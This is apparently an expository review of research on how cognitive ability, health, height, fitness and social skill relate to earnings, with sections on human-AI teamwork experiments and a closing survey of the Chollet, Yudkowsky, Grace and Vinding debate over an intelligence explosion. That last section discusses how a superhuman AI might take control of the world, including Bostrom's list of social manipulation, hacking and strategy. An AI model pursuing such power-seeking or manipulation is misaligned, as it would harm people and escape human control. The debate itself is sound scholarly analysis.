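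This design comes closer to showing cause than a correlation does. When Dobkin and colleagues controlled for every permanent difference between people, which would include differences in cognitive ability, the estimated loss was still $9,459. However, losing a job can damage health, and because the interviews were two years apart, it is hard to be sure whether the job loss or the health problem came first. The estimated loss fell to $2,338 when the researchers used only people who completed every interview. That estimate has a margin of error of about $12,000 either way, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the main result. The study also leaves out people who died before their next interview, and it was not designed to measure the slow effects of chronic illness.

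Illness can greatly reduce the earnings of the people who fall ill and still explain very little of the variation in earnings across a population. Suppose 10 per cent of people have recently been admitted to hospital with a serious illness, each loses $9,000 a year, and earnings have a standard deviation of $45,000. The admissions then explain 0.1 × 0.9 × (9,000/45,000)², or about 0.4 per cent, of the variance in earnings, a correlation of 0.06. Most people in such a sample are healthy enough to work, so the figure can't be used to predict how an agent with no body, such as an AI system, would fare.

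The financial cost of an illness also depends on where people live. Social insurance replaced about 10 per cent of the lost earnings of Americans in their fifties, but over 60 per cent for those aged 60 to 64, who could claim a state pension from 62. Dobkin and colleagues cite a Danish study in which earnings fell by a similar 15 to 20 per cent and insurance replaced almost half of the loss. In *The Economic Consequences of Hospitalizations for Older Workers Across Countries*, Mommaerts, Raza and Zheng applied the same method to the United States, China and 13 European countries and found that people in Northern and Southern Europe were largely protected from the economic harm that Americans suffered.

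### Fitness at 18 and later pay

Rooth (2011), in *Work out or out of work*, linked Swedish men's fitness at enlistment to their adult earnings. He compared brothers to remove the influence of shared family background, and found that fitter men earned 4 to 5 per cent more. Controlling for non-cognitive skills reduced the difference to 2 per cent.

More than half of the fitness premium therefore overlaps with non-cognitive traits such as persistence. A persistent teenager may train harder and later work harder, in which case fitness itself adds little to his pay. But sport may also teach persistence, and controlling for persistence would then hide part of the benefit of being fit.

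Studies of exercise in other countries face the same difficulty. An IZA World of Labor review concludes that sport and exercise can raise earnings substantially but that their effects on employment and working hours are unclear. Verhaest and Baert (2023) point out in *Mens Sana in Corpore Sano!* that studies designed to isolate the effect of sport have found benefits only for particular groups or outcomes.

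### Job applications that mention sport

Rooth sent fictitious applications to real Swedish vacancies and randomly varied whether they mentioned sport, to separate employers' reaction to sport from their reaction to everything else about an applicant. Mentioning sport raised the share of applications that got a positive reply by about 2 percentage points, and by about twice as much in physically demanding occupations. This suggests that employers thought sporty applicants would be better at physical work.

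Verhaest and Baert ran a similar experiment in Belgium, with different results. Between November 2015 and March 2016, they sent a pair of applications from young job seekers to each of 1,092 vacancies. One applicant in each pair listed one or two activities, either physical (fitness training, badminton or volleyball) or mental (mindfulness, chess or bridge). Employers replied positively to 38.2 per cent of these applicants and 36.7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

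Physical and mental activities each raised the reply rate by about 1 point. If employers had taken sport as a sign of strength or good looks, volleyball should have helped more than chess. The benefit was also concentrated in jobs that required neither a degree nor much physical effort, where listing an activity raised the rate by 7.6 points, compared with only about 2 points in physically demanding jobs that did not require a degree. Verhaest and Baert suggest that employers filling demanding jobs may rely on qualifications instead, but call this speculative.

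The Belgian estimate for physical activities has a 95 per cent range from about −2 to +4 points, which includes the Swedish result. An American experiment that Verhaest and Baert cite found a drop of 1.5 points, also not significant. The average effect is therefore probably small, but the three experiments do not show whether it is zero. Because nobody was hired, the experiments measure only what employers infer from a line on a CV, not how well fit applicants work.

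### Why taller people earn more

Taller people earn more on average in several countries. Using a British survey, Case, Paxson and Islam found in *Making Sense of the Labor Market Height Premium* that each extra inch of height was associated with 1.5 per cent higher wages for both men and women. Differences in education explained half of this premium, and differences in occupation and industry explained half of the rest, leaving about 0.4 per cent per inch.

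Researchers disagree about why taller people earn more. In *The Effect of Adolescent Experience on Labor Market Outcomes*, Persico, Postlewaite and Silverman (2004) found that among white men, adult height had almost no relation to wages once they controlled for height as a teenager. This is evidence against the idea that employers simply favour tall adults, because in that case men who grew late should earn as much as other men of the same adult height. Family resources did not explain the advantage of being tall as a teenager, but part of it came through school sports and clubs, where tall teenagers may have gained social skills or confidence.

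Case and Paxson (2008), in *Stature and Status*, argued that height is mainly a sign of cognitive ability. In American and British data, taller children had higher average test scores, and those scores explained a large part of their higher wages as adults. Children with higher scores also had earlier growth spurts. Height at 16 may therefore predict wages better than adult height does because it is more closely linked to cognitive ability, even if being tall at school has no social benefit.

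A third explanation is that tall people are physically more capable. Lundborg, Nystedt and Rooth (2009), in *The Height Premium in Earnings*, used enlistment records for all Swedish men aged 28 to 38 in 2003. Controlling for physical capacity reduced the height premium by about 80 per cent, and adding cognitive and non-cognitive skills removed the rest.

These shares cannot be added together, because the traits overlap. A height premium can be split up like this:

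premium per inch = direct effect of height + Σⱼ (extra amount of trait j per inch × extra pay per unit of trait j)

If a study controls only for physical capacity, its estimate of the value of physical capacity includes part of the value of any other trait that fit or strong men tend to have. The 80 per cent therefore includes some of what cognitive and social skills contribute. A study that controls only for test scores can overstate the value of cognitive ability in the same way.

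By a rough calculation, cognitive ability could plausibly explain a quarter to a half of the wage premium for taller men. One standard deviation (SD) of men's height is about 2.7 inches, which at the British rate is worth about 4 per cent of wages. Among Swedish men, scoring one SD higher on the enlistment test was associated with roughly 10 per cent higher wages. If men one SD taller score 0.2 SD higher on the test, cognitive ability explains 2 of the 4 percentage points. If they score 0.1 SD higher, it explains 1.

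*Height and Earnings* (2014), a later paper by the Swedish team, covered 450,000 men, including 150,000 siblings. It again found that cognitive skills, non-cognitive skills and muscular strength mattered, as did family background, but this time a substantial height premium remained after all the controls. The premium came from very short men, who earned little mostly because they worked in low-paid occupations. The extra height of chief executives may therefore mostly reflect other traits that go with being tall.

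The 2014 result also makes the British figure of 0.4 per cent harder to interpret. If employers keep very short people out of well-paid occupations, a study that controls for occupation excludes the effect of that discrimination from the height premium. But short people may choose different work, or lack some skill that the military did not measure, so the Swedish data do not prove discrimination.

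### How employers judge people by their bodies

Weight raises the same question as height, since employers can see both. *Obesity, Earnings, Skills, and Health among 450,000 Swedish Men* (2010) found that obese men earned about 18 per cent less than others before any controls. They also tended to be less fit and to have lower cognitive and non-cognitive scores, and these differences were linked to the pay gap.

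The paper suggests that employers practise statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by the average of his group. An employer who cannot observe an applicant's skills might treat obesity as a sign of low skill. A skilled obese man would then be paid less because of the average skill of obese men. However, employers who ignored weight and rewarded only skill would also pay obese men less on average if they were less skilled. Measured skills can therefore account for the pay gap without showing how employers made their decisions.

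### Links between cognitive ability, fitness and survival

Poor nutrition or illness in childhood can stunt growth and impair brain development. If a study finds that taller or fitter adults earn more, better childhood conditions may explain the result. Comparing siblings controls for the conditions they shared, but one may have had an illness that the other did not.

*Cardiovascular fitness is associated with cognition in young adulthood* compared men's results on a cycling test and an intelligence test at age 18. Fitter men had higher intelligence scores, and the link was about as strong within pairs of identical twins, who share their genes and usually their home. The study attributed at least 80 per cent of the link to experiences that the twins did not share, and less than 15 per cent to genes.

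Differences in exercise could be the cause, but so could differences in illness or in how hard each twin tried on the day. Muscle strength was unrelated to intelligence, which is some evidence against the effort explanation, because a strength test also takes effort. It also suggests that different physical traits are linked to pay for different reasons. Strength may help explain why tall men earn more, but probably not because stronger men have higher cognitive ability.

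Cognitive ability may also protect health, since it can help people follow medical advice, avoid risks and get safer jobs. Deary and colleagues cite correlations of 0.15 to 0.2 between childhood scores and mortality, which are small but can mean a considerable difference in the chance of dying early. If a quarter of a generation dies before 70, a correlation of 0.2 in the bell-curve model implies that about 31 per cent of people who scored one SD below average as children die before that age, compared with 19 per cent of those who scored one SD above.

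Adult illness cannot have lowered a childhood test score, but early illness or poverty could have lowered the score and also shortened the person's life. If cognitive ability protects health, studies of pay at 40 miss some of its benefit because they do not count working years later lost to illness or death. Studies that control for adult health may also understate the effect of cognitive ability on earnings.

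## Social skill and the performance of teams

Most jobs involve some work with other people, and team members can draw on skills they lack themselves. Someone who works well with others may therefore achieve more than their test scores would predict. For example, tall teenagers may grow up to earn more partly because school sports and clubs teach them to get on with other people. Economists have looked for the effect of social skill in wage surveys and, more recently, in experiments that move people from team to team.

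### How social skill could raise output

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming (2017) models two workers who must each complete the same long list of tasks. A worker's cognitive skill is their average productivity across the list. Each worker is relatively better at some tasks than at others, so both produce more if they specialise and swap, as countries do when they trade. Social skill reduces the output lost in swapping. A clever worker who communicates badly loses much of the benefit of each swap, and so does too many tasks alone.

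Let S be the share of a task's value that survives a swap, which depends on the social skill of both workers. Let θ measure how much the two workers' relative productivity varies from task to task. The share of tasks that each worker keeps for themselves, n, is then:

n = −ln(S) / θ

If the two workers have equal cognitive skill, Deming's equations imply that working together multiplies each one's output by exp(θ(1 − n)²/4), as long as n is below 1. The table shows some results.

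| Value that survives a swap (S) | Tasks kept, θ = 1 | Extra output, θ = 1 | Tasks kept, θ = 2 | Extra output, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 65% |
| 67% | 41% | 9% | 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 69% | 2% | 35% | 24% |

When θ is zero, neither worker gains from swapping tasks, and only cognitive skill matters. Deming therefore expected social skill to pay most in varied, unpredictable jobs such as management. He also expected the two kinds of skill to reinforce each other, because a worker who produces twice as much alone gains twice as many dollars from the same percentage improvement.

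The model covers only one way social skill could raise pay. A charming employee might also persuade a manager to pay them more without producing anything extra, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish using wage survey data.

### The growth of socially demanding jobs

Deming used a US government survey of what each occupation involves. He counted a job as socially demanding if it scored above the median on coordination, negotiation, persuasion and awareness of other people's reactions. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of the US labour force in such jobs grew by 11.8 percentage points. Jobs that also required a lot of mathematics accounted for 7.2 points of this growth. The share in jobs that needed mathematics but little social skill, including many in engineering and science, fell by 3.3 points.

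A shortage of qualified engineers probably did not cause that decline, because it should also have pushed up their wages. Real hourly wages rose by only about 6 per cent in mathematical jobs with little social contact, compared with 26 per cent in jobs that required both mathematical and social skills. Deming still found growth in socially demanding jobs after leaving out management, health care and education.

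Like Edin and colleagues, he linked the trend partly to computers, which were still very poor at dealing with people. This explanation fits the period he studied better than the present, because language models can now hold a conversation and persuade people.

### Whether cognitive and social skill reinforce each other

Deming studied individual workers using the NLSY79, the survey of young Americans that Borghans and colleagues had also used. The survey has no test of social skill, so he combined people's ratings of how sociable they were as adults and had been at age six with the number of high school clubs they had joined and whether they had played a school sport. This measure had a correlation of 0.26 with scores on the AFQT, the military's achievement test.

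Deming found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on social skill earned 10.7 per cent more. When he controlled for scores on the AFQT, a cognitive test, the difference fell to 5.5 per cent, while a standard deviation on the AFQT was associated with 20.6 per cent higher wages. Measurement error probably explains part of that gap, since a few questions about shyness and school clubs measure social skill only crudely.

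Cognitive and social skills seemed to reinforce each other. One SD more social skill was worth 4.9 per cent in wages for someone with an average AFQT score, 6.8 per cent for someone one SD above average, and 3.0 per cent for someone one SD below. The model predicts a larger dollar gain for more able workers but the same percentage gain, so the skills reinforced each other more than it predicts. Deming reasoned that if all his measures were noisy versions of a single ability, cognitive skill should reinforce his measure of self-esteem and sense of control in the same way, but that interaction was not statistically significant.

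This result is fragile, however. Controlling for years of education cut the extra benefit from 1.9 to about 1 per cent. The benefit disappeared when Deming compared the NLSY79 with the later NLSY97, which required him to study only people aged 25 to 33 and to measure social skill by sociability alone. He attributed the disappearance to these two changes, each of which weakened the result in the original data without eliminating it.

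The comparison of the two surveys gives clearer evidence of change over time:

| Difference associated with one SD more skill, ages 25 to 33 | NLSY79 | NLSY97 |
|---|---|---|
| Social skill: chance of full-time work | +0.7 points | +3.0 points |
| Social skill: wages | +2.0% | +3.7% |
| Cognitive skill: chance of full-time work | +6.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Cognitive skill: wages | +20.3% | +15.1% |

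Between the two surveys, the wage return to social skill rose and the return to cognitive skill fell, much as in the Swedish military records. Cognitive skill still predicted wages about four times as strongly as social skill did in the later survey. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same two surveys and found that the rising return to social skill went mainly to college-educated workers.

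Deming also followed individuals as they changed jobs, which removes the effect of any fixed trait. People earned more after moving to a more socially demanding occupation, and the most sociable people gained the most. The effect is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text gives a gain of 3.9 per cent for a person of average social skill who moves to an occupation 10 percentiles higher in social demands, but the coefficient in the accompanying table implies about 0.4 per cent.

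### Measuring what one person adds to a team

Wages reflect many things besides teamwork, and people choose their colleagues. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, avoided both problems with an experiment. They first tested people's skills individually, then assigned each person at random to several teams and predicted how well each team would do from its members' individual results. In simplified form:

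team score = predicted score from members' individual skills + remainder

A person's "team player" effect is the average difference between their teams' actual and predicted scores. If their teams are predicted to score 50 but average 54, the effect is 4 points. One team could beat its prediction because of luck or a brilliant teammate, but if the person's teams keep doing so as the teammates change, the person is probably responsible.

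The researchers used three tasks, Optimization, Memory and Shapes, to estimate the effect and a fourth, Cryptography, to validate it (*Supplement to "Team Players"*, 2021). They chose tasks that needed only small changes to suit either one person or a group, so that individual and team scores would be comparable.

Some people consistently made their teams perform better than predicted. They scored significantly higher on an established test of social intelligence, but did not differ from others in IQ, personality, education or gender. Some evidence also suggested that they got their teammates to try harder.

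Members with high IQs did help their teams. What remained of a team's score could still have little connection with IQ, because Weidmann and Deming had already subtracted the part that members' individual skills predicted, and people with high IQs tend to have more of those skills. They found that social skill improved team performance about as much as IQ did. Their measure of social skill combined the social intelligence test with the team player effect. This may favor social skill in the comparison, since part of the measure came from watching people in teams, while IQ came from a test they took alone.

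### Collective intelligence and its critics

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and gave every group a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the researchers called the common factor collective intelligence, by analogy with g in individuals. Groups scored higher when their members shared the conversation more equally and when they were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Deming notes that the link with judging emotions held even after Woolley and colleagues controlled for the members' average intelligence.

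Members' intelligence was only weakly related to their group's score. One reason is that random groups differ less in average IQ than individuals differ in IQ, because high and low scorers partly cancel out. If IQ has an SD of 15 among individuals, the average IQ of random groups of three has an SD of less than 9. This smaller spread weakens the correlation, much as range restriction does in hiring studies. But averaging also narrows the differences in emotion reading, so it does not explain why emotion reading predicted group performance better than intelligence did.

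In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson questioned whether the factor exists, arguing that performance on different group tasks was too weakly related to justify a general ability. Their objection matters because, as with g, the method extracts a leading factor from any data. If groups do k tasks and every pair of tasks has a correlation of r, the leading factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. With five tasks, that is 44 per cent when r is 0.3, 28 per cent when r is 0.1, and 20 per cent when the tasks are unrelated. Chance raises the last figure in small samples.

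Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis that pooled many studies. They concluded that the factor was robust, and that how a group worked together predicted it better than the skill of individual members. Because Woolley was involved, this was not an independent test. Emotion reading and turn-taking could improve performance on many tasks even if groups have no single general ability, so the evidence that they help groups does not depend on settling the dispute.

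### Testing leaders with AI followers

Experiments that move people between teams are expensive because many participants must be available at once. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether language models could replace the other team members. They had 249 people each lead six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half led the human teams first.

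Each team had to solve puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. Everyone received some clues that the whole team shared and some that nobody else had. Followers could exchange messages only with the leader, who had to draw out their clues, ignore irrelevant ones and divide 100 per cent among five possible answers. Sometimes the clues left several answers equally likely, and the right response was to give those answers equal percentages.

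Replacing an average leader with one who was one SD better raised a team's score by about 0.65 SD. Leaders one SD above average solved 53 per cent of the problems correctly, and leaders one SD below solved 10 per cent. Squaring 0.65 implies that leaders accounted for about 42 per cent of the variance in team scores. The paper's figure is higher, at least half, but it includes some luck because six teams are too few for chance to average out.

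Cognitive skill explained part of this difference. Before the team tasks, Weidmann and colleagues had measured the leaders' fluid intelligence, typing speed and ability to solve similar puzzles alone. When the researchers controlled for these skills, the effect of having a leader who was one SD better fell to about 0.55 SD, which corresponds to 30 per cent of the variance. The measured skills therefore overlapped with a little under 30 per cent of what leaders contributed. Errors in measuring the skills would make this share too low.

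Fluid intelligence was still among the strongest predictors of success, along with decision-making skill and the ability to recognise emotions in faces. Emotion recognition correlated with a leader's results at 0.45 in human teams and 0.37 in AI teams. The correlation in human teams fell to 0.26 after the researchers controlled for puzzle skill. Age, gender, ethnicity and education made no clear difference.

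IQ may have mattered more here than it did for the "team players" partly because the leader had to combine the clues and make the final decision. The better leaders' conversations also resembled those in Woolley's more successful groups. These leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams and said "we" more often, but did not write more words.

Leaders' scores with AI teams predicted their scores with human teams well, with a correlation of 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise. Controlling for the leader's puzzle skills lowered these correlations to 0.52 and 0.69. The correction from 0.67 to 0.81 implies that an average over six teams has a reliability of roughly 0.83, much higher than the 0.52 to 0.60 for a single supervisor's rating. The AI test cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human one.

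Weidmann and colleagues had not yet tested whether either score predicts leadership outside the laboratory, which an employer would need to know. Their puzzles had correct answers, and no leader had to deal with a follower who wanted the leader's job. Leaders who expressed more positive feeling did better with human followers, but this link was weaker with AI followers.

Willingness to lead was a poor guide to ability. People who overrated their own performance were more eager to lead again, with correlations of 0.27 for human teams and 0.29 for AI teams. If groups choose leaders from those who volunteer, overconfidence may help people gain influence even when it does not help their teams.

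### Who works well with an AI assistant

Using an AI assistant resembles leading a team of one, because the user decides what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, compared how 667 people performed on reasoning questions with and without an assistant. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23.

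People who were good at solving problems alone still performed best with AI, but those with lower ability gained the most from it. An assistant like this would narrow the gap between high and low scorers, so a test taken without AI would predict less accurately what people can produce with its help.

Riedl and Weidmann separately estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, and found that the two abilities were distinct. People with stronger theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes, did better with AI but not on their own. This may be because they give the model information it lacks, or notice when its answer doesn't fit what they asked. The quality of the AI's answers also varied with moment-to-moment changes in how much a user took the AI's perspective.

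*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports further results from the same study. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, and those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the others too, with a correlation of 0.80. Simply copying the AI's answers would not produce this pattern, although a model that fails a question on its own may sometimes get it right in conversation.

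Users changed a wrong answer to a right one on 17 to 19 per cent of the easiest questions and 31 to 38 per cent of the hardest. Part of that rise is expected because people get more of the hard questions wrong to begin with. Riedl and Rosas estimate that AI would not help someone with a theory of mind score of zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

All these gains are relative to people working alone, so they don't show whether a person adds anything to an AI system. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier experiments and found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies in that review and argues that people need feedback and practice to learn when to rely on the AI. If so, one-off experiments may understate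 what experienced users can do.

A model's test score is also an unreliable guide to how useful it will be. *ChatBench* turned 396 questions from MMLU, a standard AI benchmark, into 7,336 conversations between users and two language models. The models' accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were when using them. Newer models are far more capable than those in these experiments, so a user who simply accepts their answers may do well without much skill.

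Groups made up entirely of AI agents also have trouble coordinating. In an experiment by Riedl and Rosas, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent responds to "too low" by raising its guess, the group overshoots. Some groups were given distinct personas, while others were given personas and also told to think about what the other agents might do. Agents given both settled into complementary roles. Across the groups, shared aims and distinct roles predicted success only in combination. An individual agent's reasoning score would not predict whether its group would achieve that combination.

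## A dispute over what human IQ says about superhuman AI

The studies of income, rank and patents all compare people with one another. Writers on AI have used the same kind of evidence to argue about superhuman AI, meaning systems that would outperform the best humans at almost every mental task. Some expect an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds an improved version, which builds a better one still. They think the resulting system could take control of the world. Sceptics reply that very intelligent people have never come close to doing so, and the two sides disagree about whether this is evidence about machines.

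### Chollet's argument from extreme IQs

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, set out the sceptical case in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The argument has three steps:

1. If the brain were the defining factor in solving problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world.
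2. In practice they do neither.
3. An AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would therefore probably achieve no more than a clever person does today.

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, so they had little to apply their gifts to. He thought people today are also limited more by their environment than by their brains.

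The bell-curve model helps show how much the first two steps prove. If the curve held at the extremes, about eight people alive today would be 6 SD above average in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of 190. If ability and power were perfectly correlated, they would be the eight most powerful people in the world. If the correlation were 0.3, they would average 1.8 SD above the mean for power, only around the top 4 per cent. The fact that geniuses don't rule the world is therefore good evidence against a correlation near 1, but we should expect this with the modest correlations researchers find.

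The third step goes beyond this evidence. Ability can help without being the defining factor. At a correlation of 0.3, people with an IQ of 130 are about five times as likely as average scorers to reach the top 1 per cent. Chollet's conclusion that a superhuman brain would add nothing would also require the benefits of ability to stop near the human maximum. Brown, Wai and Chabris looked for a stopping point within the human range and did not find one.

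### Yudkowsky's reply from the narrow human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned about superhuman AI, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one would happen.

His main point, which he supported with an argument from genetics, was that all humans have nearly the same brain. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. He concluded that complex mental machinery must be almost universal, so Einstein's brain could have differed from other people's only in small ways. A machine, by contrast, might have a brain 100 times larger than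 a normal human's or 10,000 times faster.

The statistics of range restriction support part of this reply. Suppose that success is the sum of ability and everything else, such as luck, health and family. Let σ be the standard deviation of ability, τ the standard deviation of everything else, and b the effect of one unit of ability. If ability is unrelated to the other influences, its correlation with success is:

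r = bσ / √(b²σ² + τ²)

With b = 1, σ = 1 and τ = 3.2, the correlation is 0.3. If ability varied five times as much, the correlation would be 0.84, even though each unit of ability would help just as much as before. The correlation among humans can therefore be low even if differences in ability larger than any found among humans would have a large effect.

However, the formula doesn't show that such an effect exists. If the straight line continued, a system 20 SD above the human average, in otherwise average human circumstances, would be 6 SD above average for success. Human data can't test that prediction because no human has been that far from the average. It is also unclear what 20 SD would mean for a machine, since IQ only ranks people within a population.

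Chollet's critics often mention John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability. Yudkowsky argued that von Neumann's life tells us little about AI. We would expect von Neumann to achieve about as much in a world where a far larger and faster brain could transform everything as in a world where it could not. In the language of probability:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if superhuman AI would be powerful) / P(evidence if it would not)

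If both probabilities are 0.9, the odds stay the same. But they are probably not quite equal. If geniuses had regularly taken over countries, forecasters would have cited this as evidence that superhuman AI would be powerful, so the fact that they haven't must be at least slight evidence against it. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.9, the odds would fall by about a ninth. The human evidence should therefore make people a little more sceptical that AI would be powerful, but it doesn't settle the question.

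### What chimpanzees and Go show

Yudkowsky also asked why Chollet's reasoning would not apply to chimpanzees. Humans have walked on the Moon, though even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. Someone who had studied only differences among chimpanzees would have badly underestimated what a different kind of brain could do.

This is a strong objection to treating the best member of one species as a limit on all minds. It is weaker evidence about what a single clever agent can achieve, because humans differ from chimpanzees in language and culture as well as in individual reasoning. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without rockets. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.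 The Moon landing required an enormous amount of techne built up over many generations.

Yudkowsky's other example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started from scratch and in three days surpassed all the knowledge of the game that human players had accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky concluded that neither the best human nor human civilisation as a whole sets a general limit on what a machine can do, and he challenged sceptics to explain why AI research or the stock market should be an exception.

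One possible answer is that Go is unusually easy to practise. A computer can simulate it perfectly, play games at high speed, and determine the winner immediately. A system trying to run a company or win an election has no perfect simulator and must learn partly from people, who respond at their own speed and may try to stop it. AlphaGo Zero is therefore convincing evidence that machines can far exceed human skill, but extending the example to gaining power requires an assumption about how much slow, real-world experience a system needs. Yudkowsky replied to a similar point that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. That is correct, but neither he nor Chollet showed how much experience is needed.

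They also disagreed about whether general intelligence exists at all. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the theorem counts bizarre worlds in which the past tells us nothing about the future, and that we do not live in one. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule estimates the chance of another head as:

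P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is about 67 per cent. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73 per cent. People are more general still, because they also notice patterns such as strict alternation between heads and tails. Generality comes in degrees, and the theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than a human.

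### Grace on shared knowledge

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made a different objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argued that forecasters have misunderstood where human power comes from. In her example, Alice is a genius in the Stone Age and Bob is an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that millions of people discovered and shared, and from banks, markets and communications that let strangers work together.

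If Grace is right, we should not expect an AI slightly more intelligent than any human to invent much better technology by itself. She points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann among them. A system twice as clever as a person would contribute more than one person would, but it would still be competing with the output of a whole society.

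Grace also gave evidence from modern life. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, or about $200 to $620 per IQ point. Elected representatives are only somewhat more intelligent than average, as Swedish records also show. Mensa, a club for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

These examples vary in strength. The earnings gap is an average, so it doesn't show how much more often high scorers reach the very top, though even there most of the variation has other causes. Mensa's lack of influence proves very little, because its members joined a social club and have no common programme. Most people with high IQs are not members, and those who hold power do so through firms, parties and universities. Together, the earnings and political data support the claim that ability is one advantage among several, which is weaker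 than Grace's suggestion that it isn't a large factor in success.

The other advantages she listed include money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. She knew of no reason to assume that a lead in intelligence would eventually outweigh a rival's lead in all of these. Compound growth could be one reason. If a clever agent started with a thousandth of its rival's resources but increased them by 20 per cent a year while the rival managed 5 per cent, the clever agent would catch up in about 52 years. But the growth advantage would have to last, and rivals can copy successful ideas, hire clever advisers or refuse to trade. Zagorsky's failure to find a clear link between test scores and wealth is some evidence against strong compounding among humans.

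Grace conceded that her argument might make little difference. AI systems could probably absorb humanity's shared knowledge and coordinate with one another better than people can. If those abilities are the source of human power, AI might be in an even better position than a focus on individual intelligence suggests. She concluded that catastrophe from AI was a reasonable concern, but saw no reason to consider it overwhelmingly likely.

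### Whether chess shows a wide human range

Grace anticipated Yudkowsky's point that humans are too similar for their differences to be informative, and answered it with chess ratings. On the Elo scale, the gap d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Grace put the gap between the best and worst human chess players at about 2,000 Elo points. At that gap, the weaker player would expect to score the equivalent of about one win in 100,000 games. For comparison, she used guesses from an internet forum to put the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points. Chess programs also took decades to cross the human range, from amateur play in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997.

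The human range in chess is wide enough to matter. Whether it is wide compared with the space below it depends on which forum guess is used, since the human range of 2,000 points is five times the lower guess but less than three-quarters of the higher one. Practice also accounts for much of the difference between a champion and a beginner, so nearly identical brains could produce very different ratings. Yudkowsky's description of brains and Grace's description of performance can therefore both be true.

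Chess is also weak evidence of how much room there is above the best humans, which Grace called "headroom" and expected to vary by task. Nobody can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, and she doubted that even a very advanced AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can. By contrast, people are so slow at arithmetic that calculators easily surpassed them. She guessed there was a lot of headroom overall, which weakens any argument that treats the human maximum as a limit.

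### Mathematical genius and the skills of ruling

Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, rejected the assumption that intelligence is what made humans dominant. Replying to the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions, he pointed out that an intelligent person without arms or legs would not escape a lion. Humans also had hands, vocal cords, an upright walk and a brain that could acquire culture. He regarded cognitive abilities as one set of tools among many, each of which helped people to develop the others.

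Vinding accepted that differences in IQ have real consequences. But he compared a single measure of intelligence to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), which summarises many activities and predicts a lot without driving those activities. He thought world GDP would be a better predictor than IQ of how many of their goals a randomly chosen person could achieve. His argument resembles the view that g is an index rather than a cause, but extends it from mental skills to everything that helps people succeed.

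Vinding also doubted that a genius such as von Neumann would be good at taking over the world. Von Neumann reportedly favoured bombing the Soviet Union immediately, which Vinding considered a sign of poor political judgment. He suggested that anyone looking for a brain suited to gaining power should study Vladimir Putin or Donald Trump. Von Neumann's example shows that mathematical ability and skill at gaining power don't always go together, but he never tried to rule anything, so it doesn't show how well he would have done.

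The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already defined the subject more broadly in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six areas in which an AI might greatly exceed humans: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A machine that excelled in all six would have social and political skills, so examples of clever people who lack those skills are no objection to Bostrom's claim that it would be powerful.

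Yudkowsky still argues that intelligence is decisive, and he too uses the word broadly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares define it as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. This is close to the ability to achieve goals, so the dispute is then over whether developers will build a system that has it. High scores in mathematics or programming don't settle this, because strategic and social skills may not improve along with them.

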